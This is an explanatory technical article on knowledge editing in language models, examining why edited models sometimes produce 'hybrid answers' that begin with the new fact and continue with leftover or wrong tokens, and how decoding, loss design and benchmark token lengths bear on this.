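# Hybrid answers after knowledge editing: when a language model starts with the new fact and finishes with something else

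## How an edited model writes an answer of several tokens

Knowledge editing means changing one stored fact in a trained language model while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. Someone picks a question, such as which football club Lionel Messi plays for, and a new answer, and an editing method alters the model to give that answer. The new answer is called the edit target. The model's answer before the edit, true or false, is called the original answer.

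An edited model sometimes writes only part of the new answer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe a case in which the edit target was "trance" and the edited model wrote "trit", which contains the first token of the target but not the second. "Hybrid answer" is not a standard term. Here it means an answer that begins with one or more tokens of the edit target and continues with tokens of the original answer, or with something else that is wrong. How a model can produce such an answer depends on how it chooses tokens and on what the edit changes.

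### Tokens and the probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these tokens. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer strings take several. In Park and Jo's example, "trance" is split into "tr" and "ance". Names, dates and titles often need more than one token, partly because many contain several words and partly because the words are rare. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) keeps such answers, for example "Ball Aerospace & Technologies", in its test set because anyone who uses a model to fill gaps in a database cannot know beforehand how many tokens a missing answer will have.

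Most language models write from left to right. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole answer then follows from the chain rule. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₘ,

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_m \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{m-1})$$

The prefix is the sequence of tokens already in place when the model predicts the next one, and each factor has a longer prefix than the one before.

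One token with a low probability is enough to make the probability of the whole answer low. Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give an answer with a probability of about 0.73. If the token probabilities are 0.95, 0.3 and 0.95, the answer has a probability of only about 0.27, although its first token is more likely than in the first case. A high probability for the first token therefore guarantees very little about the rest of the answer, so an edited model can start with the new fact and finish with something else.

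### What an edit changes

Researchers who study knowledge editing usually treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lionel Messi, plays for, FC Barcelona). An edit replaces only the object, for example with "Inter Miami". The subject and relation form a prompt, "Lionel Messi plays for", which the edited model should complete with the new object.

One large family of methods, locate-then-edit, looks for the weights that seem to hold a fact and then changes them directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), the method that set the pattern. It edits transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and at every token position it carries a vector, the hidden state, from layer to layer. Each layer adds to that vector the output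 of attention, which brings in information from other positions (only earlier ones in a left-to-right model), and the output of a small network called an MLP, which works on each position by itself.

To locate facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues ran it on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the representation of the subject. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored hidden states to their clean values, one at a time, to see which ones made the correct answer more likely again. Restoring a single state at layer 15, over the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that position, with a contribution that peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

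The researchers hypothesized from this that a weight matrix W inside a middle-layer MLP behaves like a lookup table. It takes in a vector that encodes the subject (the key, k) and outputs a vector that encodes what the model has stored about the subject (the value, v), so that Wk ≈ v. Under this hypothesis, editing a fact means finding the subject's key, finding a value that encodes the new fact, and changing W so that it maps the key to the new value.

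To compute the key, ROME runs the subject's name through the model after several short random lead-in texts, records the activation inside the chosen MLP at the last subject token each time, and averages the results. The key identifies the subject and contains nothing about the edit target.

**Optimising the target value.** Next comes a search for a vector that makes the model produce the edit target when it replaces the MLP's output at that one position. The weights stay as they are during the search; gradient descent adjusts only the vector, in at most 20 steps. With the chain rule written out, the loss is

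$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P_v\left(y_t \mid x_j, p, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\right) + \text{drift penalty}$$

Here p is the prompt, the xⱼ are random lead-in texts, y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the edit target, and P_v is the model's probability with v in place. The drift penalty keeps the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to what it was before the edit, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. Meng and colleagues write the first term more compactly, as the log-probability of the whole target. Park and Jo explain that, in a left-to-right model, the method appends the target to the prompt and scores each target token given the target tokens before it. The method therefore always scores "Miami" given "Inter", whether or not the model would have written "Inter".

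The search yields one vector for the entire answer. This vector sits at the subject's last token, before the answer begins, and every token of the answer has to draw on it through attention. ROME stops the search once the loss falls to 0.05. Since neither part of the loss can be negative, the complete target then has an average probability (a geometric mean over the lead-in texts) of at least 95%. If the search gets that far, the vector does support the full answer, at least on the prompts used in the search.

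**Changing the weights.** What remains is to make the MLP produce the new value by itself. ROME computes new weights in a single step:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here k\* is the subject's key, v\* is the target value, and C is a matrix of statistics about ordinary keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the denominator and the old value both cancel. C steers the change away from keys that other facts use.

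ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presented its successor, MEMIT, which edits thousands at once and spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the edited weights to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises a squared error. Because MEMIT balances the new facts against each other and against the old ones, its edited weights may only approximate the target value. AlphaEdit, a later method, finds the target value the same way MEMIT does, but also restricts the weight change to directions that should leave preserved knowledge untouched. A flaw in MEMIT's target value would therefore carry over to AlphaEdit.

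Two other common approaches are fine-tuning and trained editor networks. Fine-tuning continues ordinary gradient training on the new fact, usually in a small part of the network. It optimises nearly the same quantity as the locate-then-edit search. In the standard form, which *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) sets out, the loss is the average of −log P over the positions of the target, again with the correct earlier tokens supplied. Trained editor networks, such as MEND, are auxiliary models that learn from many sample edits how to turn a new fact into a weight change.

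### Decoding and teacher forcing

There are two ways to run an edited model on an answer. In autoregressive decoding, the model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. Greedy decoding, the simplest version, always takes the most likely token. In teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of the target given the correct earlier target tokens, even if it would have written different ones.

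An invented example shows how the two procedures differ. The edit target is "Inter Miami CF", the original answer was "FC Barcelona", and each word is one token. The edit has made "Inter" the most likely first token, but after "Inter" the model still ranks "Milan" above "Miami".

| Position | Teacher forcing: supplied after the prompt | Prediction | Greedy decoding: written so far | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
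| 1 | nothing | Inter | nothing | Inter |
| 2 | Inter | Milan | Inter | Milan |
| 3 | Inter Miami | CF | Inter Milan | full stop |

A user of this model reads "Inter Milan", a hybrid answer that first diverges from the target at the second token. Under teacher forcing, the model gets two of the three tokens right, and this fraction is the token match ratio. In the notation of Jeong and colleagues, the prediction at position t is the most probable token given the prompt and the correct tokens y₁ to yₜ₋₁, and the ratio is the share of positions where this prediction equals yₜ. The third prediction counts as correct, but it is made after a correct second token that the model never produces when it writes on its own. Teacher forcing can therefore make an edit look more successful than it is.

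Greedy decoding and teacher forcing give the model identical text up to the first mistake, so on the same prompt that mistake occurs at the same position in both. A model that gets every token right under teacher forcing will therefore also write the complete target under greedy decoding. After the first mistake, teacher forcing puts the correct token back, while greedy decoding continues from the wrong one.

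The editing loss also matches the conditions of left-to-right generation as long as the model has written the target correctly, but it has no term for what the model should do after "Inter Milan".

### Three datasets and the length of their targets

The test set strongly affects how often hybrid answers can appear in an experiment, and the most popular one is badly suited to finding any.

CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, contains 21,919 records of deliberately false facts. Each record replaces the object of a true triple with another from the same relation. For example, Pierre Curie's area of work becomes medicine. The record also holds two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about other subjects that share the true object, whose answers should not change. The true object in the record may differ from the model's answer before the edit. Park and Jo found that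 LLaDA, one of the models they edited, produced the recorded object on only 18% of the prompts about other subjects before any edit. Tracing a fragment back to the original answer therefore requires the model's own output from before the edit.

The larger problem is that most target answers are only one token long, so they cannot start with the new fact and finish with something else. Park and Jo counted target tokens in a version of CounterFact with 20,877 records. Under the tokenizer of LLaMA, a widely used family of open models, 20,534 targets have one token and the other 343 have two. In a sample of 500 records that Park and Jo used for editing, 13 targets had two tokens under the same tokenizer. LAMA, an influential earlier test of factual knowledge in language models, left out answers of several tokens, and this practice may have led to the skew.

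ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is a question-answering dataset that editing researchers adopted. Its targets are much longer than CounterFact's. Jeong and colleagues drew 3,000 edits from each dataset and found that 77.1% of the ZsRE targets had several tokens, compared with 1.3% of the CounterFact targets.

| Dataset | Count by | Targets | One token | Several tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
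| CounterFact | Park and Jo, LLaMA tokenizer | 20,877 | 20,534 (98.4%) | 343 (1.6%) |
| CounterFact, sample | Jeong and colleagues | 3,000 | 2,960 (98.7%) | 40 (1.3%) |
| ZsRE, sample | Jeong and colleagues | 3,000 | 687 (22.9%) | 2,313 (77.1%) |
| KAMEL | Park and Jo, LLaMA tokenizer | 53,287 | 8,686 (16.3%) | 44,601 (83.7%) |

Early evaluations did not use ZsRE to search for hybrids, though its long targets seem to make it the natural place to look. In the MEMIT experiments, Meng and colleagues scored ZsRE on predictions alone, because the dataset has no generation tasks. CounterFact, the other standard benchmark, has prompts for free-running text but almost no long targets. Hybrid answers could therefore go undetected on both benchmarks.

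*KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) tests what language models know when answers may have several tokens. Even without any editing, models that reached an F1 score (a measure combining precision and recall) of 52.90% on LAMA reached only 17.62% on KAMEL. Answer length is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Kalo and Fichtel note that models can do well on LAMA by educated guessing.

Park and Jo turned KAMEL into an editing test. For each fact, they chose a false target from the same relation with as many tokens as the true object, and they drew 200 facts at each length from one to four tokens. When comparing two models, they kept only facts whose objects had the same number of tokens under both tokenizers, so that a difference in results could not come from one tokenizer splitting a name into more tokens than the other.

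## What hybrid answers look like

Researchers who publish an editing method often print a few failed answers, which are the best available evidence of what hybrids look like. The kinds of failure differ in the text that follows the correct opening. This table shows invented answers for the earlier example, an edit that should change a model's answer from "FC Barcelona" to "Inter Miami CF".

| Answer after the edit | What follows the correct opening | Hybrid? |
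|---|---|---|
| Inter Barcelona | a piece of the original answer | yes |
| Inter Milan | a different wrong token | yes |
| Inter Miami CF, a club in Spain | the rest of the target, then a false statement | no |

The last answer is wrong about Spain, but it contains the whole edit target. If a model answers "Inter Miami CF" and two sentences later writes that Messi plays for Barcelona, its text also contains the whole target, so it is a retraction rather than a hybrid.

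"Inter Barcelona" suggests that the old fact survived the edit, but "Inter Milan" may only mean that the model has often seen "Milan" after "Inter". To prove that an answer contains a leftover, a researcher has to compare the model's answer to the same prompt before the edit, the edit target, and the full output after the edit. Without the original answer, the researcher can't distinguish a leftover from a new mistake. If the output stops after one token, "Inter" could be the start of the right answer or of a wrong one. The model also has to generate the output freely, without teacher forcing.

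Most published examples lack at least one of the three. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the closest published error category, partial token replacement, in which other text replaces key tokens of the target. That text is often but not always a fragment of the original output, so the label alone doesn't show where the wrong tokens came from.

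The examples below date from 2023 and 2024 and come from models with at most about seven billion parameters. They show what forms the failure can take, but are very little evidence of how often a current model would produce it.

### Wrong tokens inside names and dates

The most useful collection of failures comes from Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*. Their method, MALMEN, is a trained editor network that builds on MEND. MEND computes a separate weight change for each token and adds all the changes up, and when there are many edits the changes can partly cancel. MALMEN looks instead for a single change S to a weight matrix that does nearly the same at every token as that token's own change would have done:

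$$\min_S \; \lVert SU - D \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert S \rVert^2$$

Each column of U is the key at one token, the matching column of D is the desired change in the layer's output at that token, and the λ term keeps the solution numerically stable. One matrix has to fit all the tokens of all the edits, so the fit can be good for most of an answer and poor at a single token.

The failures come from T5-XL, a model with 2.8 billion parameters in which an encoder reads the question and a decoder writes the answer from left to right. Tan and colleagues edited it on ZsRE, with up to 16,384 facts at once, and tested each fact on the edit prompt and on a rephrasing. These are all the failures on edited facts that they list:

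| Question | Edit target | Answer to the edit prompt | Answer to the rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family of mouse hepatitis virus | Murine coronavirus | Murin coronavirus | Murin coronavirus |
| Launch date of Kosmos 611 | 28 November 1973 | 28 September 1973 | 28 September 1973 |
| Record label of Sub Noize Souljaz | Suburban Noize Records | Rawurban Noize Records | Surban Noize Records |
| Actor in *Camera Buff* | Jerzy Stuhr | correct | Jeremia Stuhr |
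| Mother of Jane Seymour | Margery Wentworth | correct | Margery Sehighworth |
| Who worked on the SR Z class | Richard Maunsell | correct | Richard Saricesell |
| Setting of *Love on a Rooftop* | San Francisco | Santori | correct |
| Death of Harry Grey, 3rd Earl of Stamford | 16 November 1739 | 17 November 1739 | correct |
| Family of Pellicia | Hesperiidae | Psperiidae | correct |

Twelve of these answers are wrong. Four are clearly hybrids in form, with at least one correct whole word before the error: "28 September 1973" (twice), "Margery Sehighworth" and "Richard Saricesell". Another six, such as "Murin coronavirus" and "Jeremia Stuhr", share only some opening characters with the target, so whether their first token is correct depends on how the tokenizer splits the word. The last two, "Rawurban Noize Records" and "Psperiidae", don't meet the definition of a hybrid answer because they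 are wrong from the first letter. Only their endings are correct, as with the "dance" that Park and Jo report for the target "trance".

The published table doesn't show where "September" came from. Tan and colleagues give the target and the answer after the edit for each of these facts, but not the answer before it. Their edits on T5-XL installed the correct answers from the dataset, and before the edit the model could have given any date for Kosmos 611, even the right one. "September" might be left over from that earlier answer, a month that the model assigns a high probability to after "28", or the effect of another edit in the same batch. The date therefore cannot count as a case of the old fact surviving.

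Tan and colleagues say that the answers usually stay close to the target, with errors generally only on individual tokens. They add that a mistake on the edit prompt often recurs on the rephrasing, but their examples only partly support this. Of the six facts that fail on the edit prompt, two fail in exactly the same way on the rephrasing, one fails with a different misspelling of the same word, and three are answered correctly.

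The remark about individual tokens needs more caution because the measurement method may have produced the pattern. Tan and colleagues do not state how they decoded the answers. In an appendix, they reproduce an older MEND experiment and say that one difference from their main experiments is that they computed its metrics over whole sequences, not token by token. This implies that the main metrics are token-wise, and the printed answers may well be teacher-forced predictions too.

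The strings themselves also suggest teacher forcing. "urban Noize Records" is a much more likely continuation of the correct opening "Sub" than of "Raw". If the answers are teacher-forced, each error looks isolated because the evaluation put the correct token back before the next prediction. "Rawurban Noize Records" would then be a series of separate guesses that no user would read as an answer.

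This doubt only partly affects the clear hybrids. The first mistake comes at the same position either way, so under greedy decoding T5-XL would still go wrong after "28", "Margery" and "Richard". Only the text after the mistake is uncertain. A freely generated date might continue as "28 September 1973" or end in another year.

Tan and colleagues list pre-edit answers in a second table, for questions that the edits should have left alone. Asked where the characters of *Sex and the City* lived, T5-XL answered "New York City" before editing and "San York City" afterwards. "AC/DC" became "Michael/DC", and "Pangaea" became "Lauraangaea". Each new answer keeps part of the original, but these questions have no edit target, so the answers cannot be hybrids. They also fit teacher forcing well. "Michael" would be a natural start for Michael Jackson in answer to a question about platinum albums, and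 a model would then predict "/DC" because the evaluation had supplied "AC". "York City" may likewise have appeared only because the evaluation supplied "New".

### Partial attributes and blended definitions

Some edits install a description instead of a name, and a model can then get part of the meaning right. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, presented REMEDI, which leaves the weights alone. It changes the hidden state of the subject's name while the model runs:

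$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

Here h_entity is the original hidden state, h_attr is the model's encoding of the new attribute, averaged over the attribute's tokens, and W and b are learned from sample edits. The new state z replaces h_entity, and the model continues generating text from there.

In one experiment, the attributes came from short biographies. The text about a man called Ronald mentions his column for *The Civil War News* and his book of portraits of Union soldiers. After the edit, GPT-J wrote that Ronald "has the occupation of professor of psychology". Hernandez and colleagues call this a partial edit because the model gets the profession right but misses that he is a professor of history. Their printed examples are text that the model generated with greedy decoding.

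The answer looks like a hybrid, with "professor of" followed by the wrong subject. But that subject cannot be left over from an original answer about Ronald, because Hernandez and colleagues used only first names so that the model would have no prior facts about the person. In another of their failures, the biography of a woman called Joy places her in women's, gender and ethnic studies, but the edited model described her as a "professor of psychology, professor of sociology, professor of anthropology" and so on without stopping. Two people with different biographies got the same first subject, which suggests that GPT-J tends to write "psychology" after "professor of". The evidence is weak, since there are only two examples and the model's answer in a third case was dietetics.

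"History" may also never have been part of the target. REMEDI's training in this experiment rewarded the right occupation label, and the main test checked whether that label ranked first among 28, so an answer describing a professor of the wrong subject could pass.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) come closer to the evidence that a proof would need in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. They replaced the definitions of 452 concepts with those of other concepts. The definitions average about 13 tokens and run up to 45, so an answer can mix old and new far more easily than when the answer is a name. For five cases, they print the generated sentence alongside the target and original definitions. These range from a perfect match to a sentence about a 1945 film unrelated to either definition.

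Two of them are relevant here. In the case they describe as partially consistent, the target was "organization responsible for production and transmission of radio and television programs", and the model wrote about "the process of creating a detailed plan" for producing such a program. The original definition concerned a law firm, which the model's answer doesn't mention. The answer also starts wrongly and then uses words from the target, which is the reverse of a hybrid answer.

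In the other case, the original definition was "sportsperson who plays beach volleyball" and the target was "prospective recipient of an award or position". The edited model wrote about someone who "has the potential to" play beach volleyball competitively. Wang and colleagues classify this as a failed edit that kept the original meaning, but "has the potential to" is not in the original definition and resembles "prospective" in the target. On this reading, the sentence opens with a paraphrase of the new definition and ends with the old one, although it shares no opening token with the target.

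The phrase "beach volleyball" may not be left over from the old definition. Wang and colleagues prompt the model with "The definition of [concept] is", and the concept here is presumably the beach volleyball player, so the model could have taken the phrase from the prompt. A convincing example would need to include a fragment of the original answer that appears in neither the prompt nor the target.

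Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge whether each generated definition was closer to the target (1), closer to the original (−1) or neither (0). The scale has no separate score for a sentence that contains half of each. After fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, 366 definitions were closer to the target and 71 were closer to the original. When a human rated 50 of the outputs, the human and GPT-4 disagreed mainly on whether to score a definition 0 or −1, and none of the disagreements involved a definition close to the target.

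The same fine-tuned model scored 100% on token-by-token accuracy, which seems to conflict with the 71 definitions closer to the original, since greedy decoding from the same prompt should have reproduced every target. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to their generation procedure, which they say involves sampling, so a small early deviation can lead the rest of the sentence away from the target. A mixed sentence may therefore be partly due to chance, and a researcher looking for remnants of the original definition would do better to use greedy decoding or draw many samples.

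### Repetition, and errors after a complete target

The wrong continuation can also come from the target itself. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) tests edits whose targets are phrases or sentences averaging 16 tokens. In its examples, MEMIT failed to install the new text after a single edit. It still failed after the edit was applied to the same item five times, and the model began to repeat parts of the target. Such an answer is a hybrid if it starts with the target's opening and then repeats part of the target instead of finishing it.

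REMEDI produced a similar loop after an edit that made the footballer Viktor Klonaridis a quarterback. The model wrote that his greatest strength was "quarterback quarterback quarterback quarterback". The first "quarterback" already completes the target, so the error is the repetition that follows, not an incomplete answer.

Several other REMEDI outputs go wrong only after the new fact is in place. An edit that moved Wiener schnitzel to Japan led GPT-J to describe it as a Japanese anime series. When Hernandez and colleagues changed the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera, the model generated a sentence that described him as a composer of opera and then gave his birthplace as Venice. They count the edit as a success and point out that the output reflected a real association between opera and Italy. But the edit did not include Euler's birthplace, so the sentence is still false. In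 a stranger case, the edit made Munich the twin city of London, and the model generated "London is a city in Munich, Germany". The output contains the full new name but gives the wrong relation between the two cities.

Longer texts give a model more chances to contradict an edit. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models for whole articles. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, they asked for one article about the tower and another about the Champ de Mars, the park where it stands. Annotators then compared each passage separately with the new statement, the old one and other facts that should have stayed true. In the automatic ratings, ROME and MEMIT scored worse on consistency with those other facts and on internal consistency, especially between the two articles. The separate comparisons can reveal a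 passage that puts the tower in both cities, but not whether the model first wrote "Rome" in full and later went back to Paris, or mixed two answers within a single name.

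## How the first token steers the rest of the answer

T5-XL wrote "28 September 1973" where the edit target was "28 November 1973", so the correct first token was not enough to produce the right month, though it would have been enough for many other answers. A model that has begun its reply to a question about the US president with "Donald" will continue with "Trump" even if no edit has trained it to, because the two words appear together so often in its pretraining text. An edit therefore rarely has to teach the model every token of a target. How many it has to teach depends on how well the model can already complete the target from its beginning, and on how likely the original fact makes a different continuation.

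### Which tokens an edit has to change

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, measured the loss of each token in the text of an edit before editing LLaMA 2. A token's loss is its −log P in the editing loss, so a token with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 and one with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1. Only certain tokens had a large loss, notably those at the beginning, and others had a small one. Liu and colleagues explain this with the president example. Whether the new answer is "Donald Trump" or "Joe Biden", the model should be able to infer the surname once it has seen the first name.

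Unedited models are also least certain at the start of an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer trivia questions and computed the entropy of its prediction at each token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. Entropy was highest at the first token and dropped sharply after it. The first token's entropy alone separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the average entropy over the whole answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports a related pattern across the layers of Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. The first token of a multi-token fact did not rank high among the candidates until about layer 25. Later tokens, with the earlier ones in place, reached a high rank in fewer layers.

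This is all true on average. The average loss at the second position can be low even when a few targets have a second token that is very hard to predict, and those targets are the ones that matter for hybrid answers.

Liu and colleagues also followed the tokens during an edit. They defined an underfitting degree (UD) for each one:

$$\text{UD} = \log P_{\text{before}}(\text{token of the model's own greedy answer}) - \log P_{\text{now}}(\text{token of the edit target})$$

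The first term is a baseline that measures how confident the unedited model is in text it would write by itself. If the UD is positive, the target token is still less likely than that baseline. If it is negative, the token has become more likely than the model's own text was before the edit, and Liu and colleagues call it overfitted. With a baseline probability of 0.82, a first token that has reached 0.3 has a UD of about +1.0, while a second token at 0.98 has a UD of about −0.18.

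When half of the tokens were overfitted, the UD still differed strongly from one token to another. Liu and colleagues call this heterogeneous token overfitting and trace it to the standard loss, which raises the probability of every target token, even those that are already likely enough. While training is still raising the probability of the tokens that started out unlikely, it pushes the ones that started out likely far above the necessary level. Liu and colleagues link this to weaker reasoning. When they fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on new facts, the loss on questions that follow from a new fact, such as who the first lady is after the president changes, first fell and then rose well above its starting value. Their proposed training method sets a separate goal for each token.

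Their diagnosis concerns reasoning and doesn't by itself explain hybrid answers. If an edit from "Joe Biden" to "Donald Trump" is stopped halfway, "Trump", which was already likely after "Donald", is even more likely, but "Donald" may still rank below "Joe". Greedy decoding then gives the complete original answer, "Joe Biden". Once "Donald" overtakes "Joe", it gives the complete target, so the model doesn't write a hybrid at any stage of this edit. A hybrid requires a target with a high-loss token somewhere after the first, such as the month in a date.

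### What happens when the model is given a first token

A direct way to test how much the first token determines is to supply it and let the model write the rest. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, did this with five unedited models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the first token of a concept and a sentence that hinted at the concept without naming it. For example, a sentence about an object with gravity strong enough to trap light hinted at "black hole". The concepts had two to four tokens, and the models completed them exactly in 89.9% of cases.

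This is close to the best case, since the sentence and the first token lead to the same concept. "Black" alone could also begin "black coffee". After an edit, the question still contains the subject whose original answer the model learned in pretraining, so the question and the first token can lead to different continuations.

In a harder test, Sok and colleagues took questions that 16 unedited models had answered wrongly and supplied the first token of the right answer. Among answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. In the rest, the model started with the right token and still gave an answer that the grading model marked as wrong, though the grader did reject some correct answers. These failures have the same form as hybrid answers, although the models were unedited. Larger models made fewer errors, but the first token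 corrected about the same share of them, between 40% and 50% in every model except three of the weakest.

Supplying the right token fixed about two thirds of the errors when that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. Many edit targets probably resemble the low-ranked tokens, because editing tests such as CounterFact use deliberately false answers that a model is unlikely to rank highly. Sok and colleagues also found that models continue a correct beginning more confidently than an incorrect one of the same type and prior probability. For an unedited model, the first token of a false target is an incorrect beginning, so pretraining may help the model less in continuing "Inter" for Messi than in continuing the start of a true answer.

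Only one of these experiments involves edited models. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to undo selected edits by restoring only the original next-token prediction. This can work only if the rest of the original text follows once the first token is restored. To test this, they made edited models start with the token that the unedited model would have written, let both models continue for up to ten tokens, and measured how often the continuations agreed. The table shows the percentage agreement on CounterFact. SimIE is a variant of ROME for long series of edits.

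| Method | GPT-2 XL, first token | GPT-2 XL, continuation | Mistral-7B, first token | Mistral-7B, continuation | LLaMA 3 8B, first token | LLaMA 3 8B, continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0 | 39.2 | 5 | 54.7 | 0 | 54.1 |
| SimIE | 0 | 36.7 | 5 | 56.8 | 1 | 53.9 |
| MEMIT | 7 | 57.3 | 5 | 52.4 | 0 | 49.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 47.2 | 5 | 56.9 | 0 | 55.5 |

The "first token" columns show that the edited model would almost never have chosen the original token without being forced to, so the edits had worked at the first position. With the original token in place, roughly half of the text after it matched the unedited model's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the first token strongly influences what follows, and that an edited model is likely to continue as it would have before the edit.

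I would expect some of this agreement whatever the edit had done, because most CounterFact answers are one token long.

The forced token is then the entire original answer, and the comparison covers only the words after it. Before editing, for example, LLaMA 3 8B named the language of the Swedish national anthem as "Swedish" and went on to call it a North Germanic language. An edit that changes the anthem's language should not change that description of Swedish, so a match there is weak evidence that forcing a first name brings back the surname. The table also doesn't show how well the continuations agree after some other forced token, which is needed to isolate the first token's effect.

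The larger limitation for hybrid answers is that Jiang and colleagues forced the first token of the original answer, not that of the target. Their result makes it plausible that an edited model returns to the old text if it starts with the old first token, which could happen when a user samples answers instead of decoding greedily. It doesn't show whether a model that starts with the new first token will finish the new answer.

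### What competes at the second token

Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, use an invented edit to illustrate how a new first token can conflict with what the model already knows. The prompt is "Lionel Messi was born in the city of", the original answer is "Rosario, Argentina" and the target is "Milan, Italy". For simplicity, they treat each word as one token. Before the edit, the model starts with "Rosario", and both the prompt and "Rosario" then make "Argentina" likely. If the answer starts with "Milan" instead, the model's knowledge of Messi still makes "Argentina" likely, but "Milan" makes "Italy" likely. If the model then continued with "Argentina", it would produce the hybrid answer "Milan, Argentina". Rozner and colleagues use the example to motivate a training method and do not measure how often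 models continue with either country.

The edit itself also affects the second token, since the editing loss trains "Italy" after "Milan". A simple model of the competition multiplies the three influences. For a candidate token w,

$$P(w) \propto A(w)\cdot B(w)\cdot E(w)$$

where A(w) is how likely the prefix alone makes the token, B(w) is how likely the original knowledge about the subject makes it, and E(w) is the factor that the edit contributes. In a real network the influences interact, and nobody can read them off separately, but the product shows how much work remains for the edit. If E is the same for all tokens, the edit has done nothing at this position.

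The probabilities in the next table are invented. The edits change the original answer "Joe Biden" to the target "Donald Trump", "3 September 1973" to "28 November 1973", and "San Diego" to "San Francisco". The last column is A times B, rescaled so that the two candidates add up to 1.

| Prefix | Candidate | A: prefix alone | B: original knowledge | Result without help from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
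| Donald | Trump (target) | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Donald | Biden (original) | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 28 | November (target) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 28 | September (original) | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| San | Francisco (target) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| San | Diego (original) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The first token "Donald" makes "Trump" 970 times as likely as "Biden", but the model's original knowledge makes "Biden" only 18 times as likely as "Trump", which is far too little to compensate. The edit therefore only has to get the model to write "Donald" for "Trump" to follow.

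**An open prefix.** "28" can precede any month, so it gives "November" no advantage over "September". The original knowledge decides, and the model writes "28 September 1973" unless the edit makes "November" more than 15 times as likely relative to "September" as it was before. An edit that succeeds at the day and falls short of this factor at the month produces a hybrid with a real leftover from the original answer. The year is no obstacle here, because both dates have the same one. (The original date is an invention, like the probabilities.)

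The target, "San Francisco", and the original answer, "San Diego", both begin with "San", so the model would have written that token without any edit. At the second token, the edit has to make "Francisco" more than 12 times as likely relative to "Diego" as before. If it fails, the model writes "San Diego", which technically meets the definition of a hybrid but is just the original answer. An edit that changed nothing would give the same result, so the matching first token is no evidence that the edit had any effect, and researchers counting hybrids should leave such cases out.

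For some kinds of fact, many answers share their first token with another answer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) measured the percentage of distinct answers that do so in each of 47 relations. It was above 25% in six relations and highest for a person's mother (61%), father (58%) and university (45%). Of the 69 universities, 29 begin with "University", so an original answer and a different target drawn at random from that list would both begin with it about 17% of the time. An editing test that picks false targets from the same relation, as CounterFact does, could therefore contain many such pairs when the answers are universities.

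### Which targets should be most at risk

The worked cases suggest that the length of a target matters less than the number of real choices left after the first token. "Donald Trump" leaves none. A date can leave two, the month and the year, and a common first name leaves the choice of surname. The tokenizer can also leave many endings open by splitting a word early. Park and Jo's target "trance" starts with the token "tr", which begins many English words and does little to determine the rest of this one.

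An open prefix is most likely to be followed by part of the original answer when that answer is of the same type as the target. "September" fits after "28" just as well as "November" does, so the model can return to the original answer without producing an odd phrase. "Barcelona" fits badly after "Inter", and a model that fails there may be more likely to write "Milan", which is wrong but doesn't come from the original answer. If this is right, models should return to the original answer more often with dates than with club names, where they should instead produce familiar but wrong completions.

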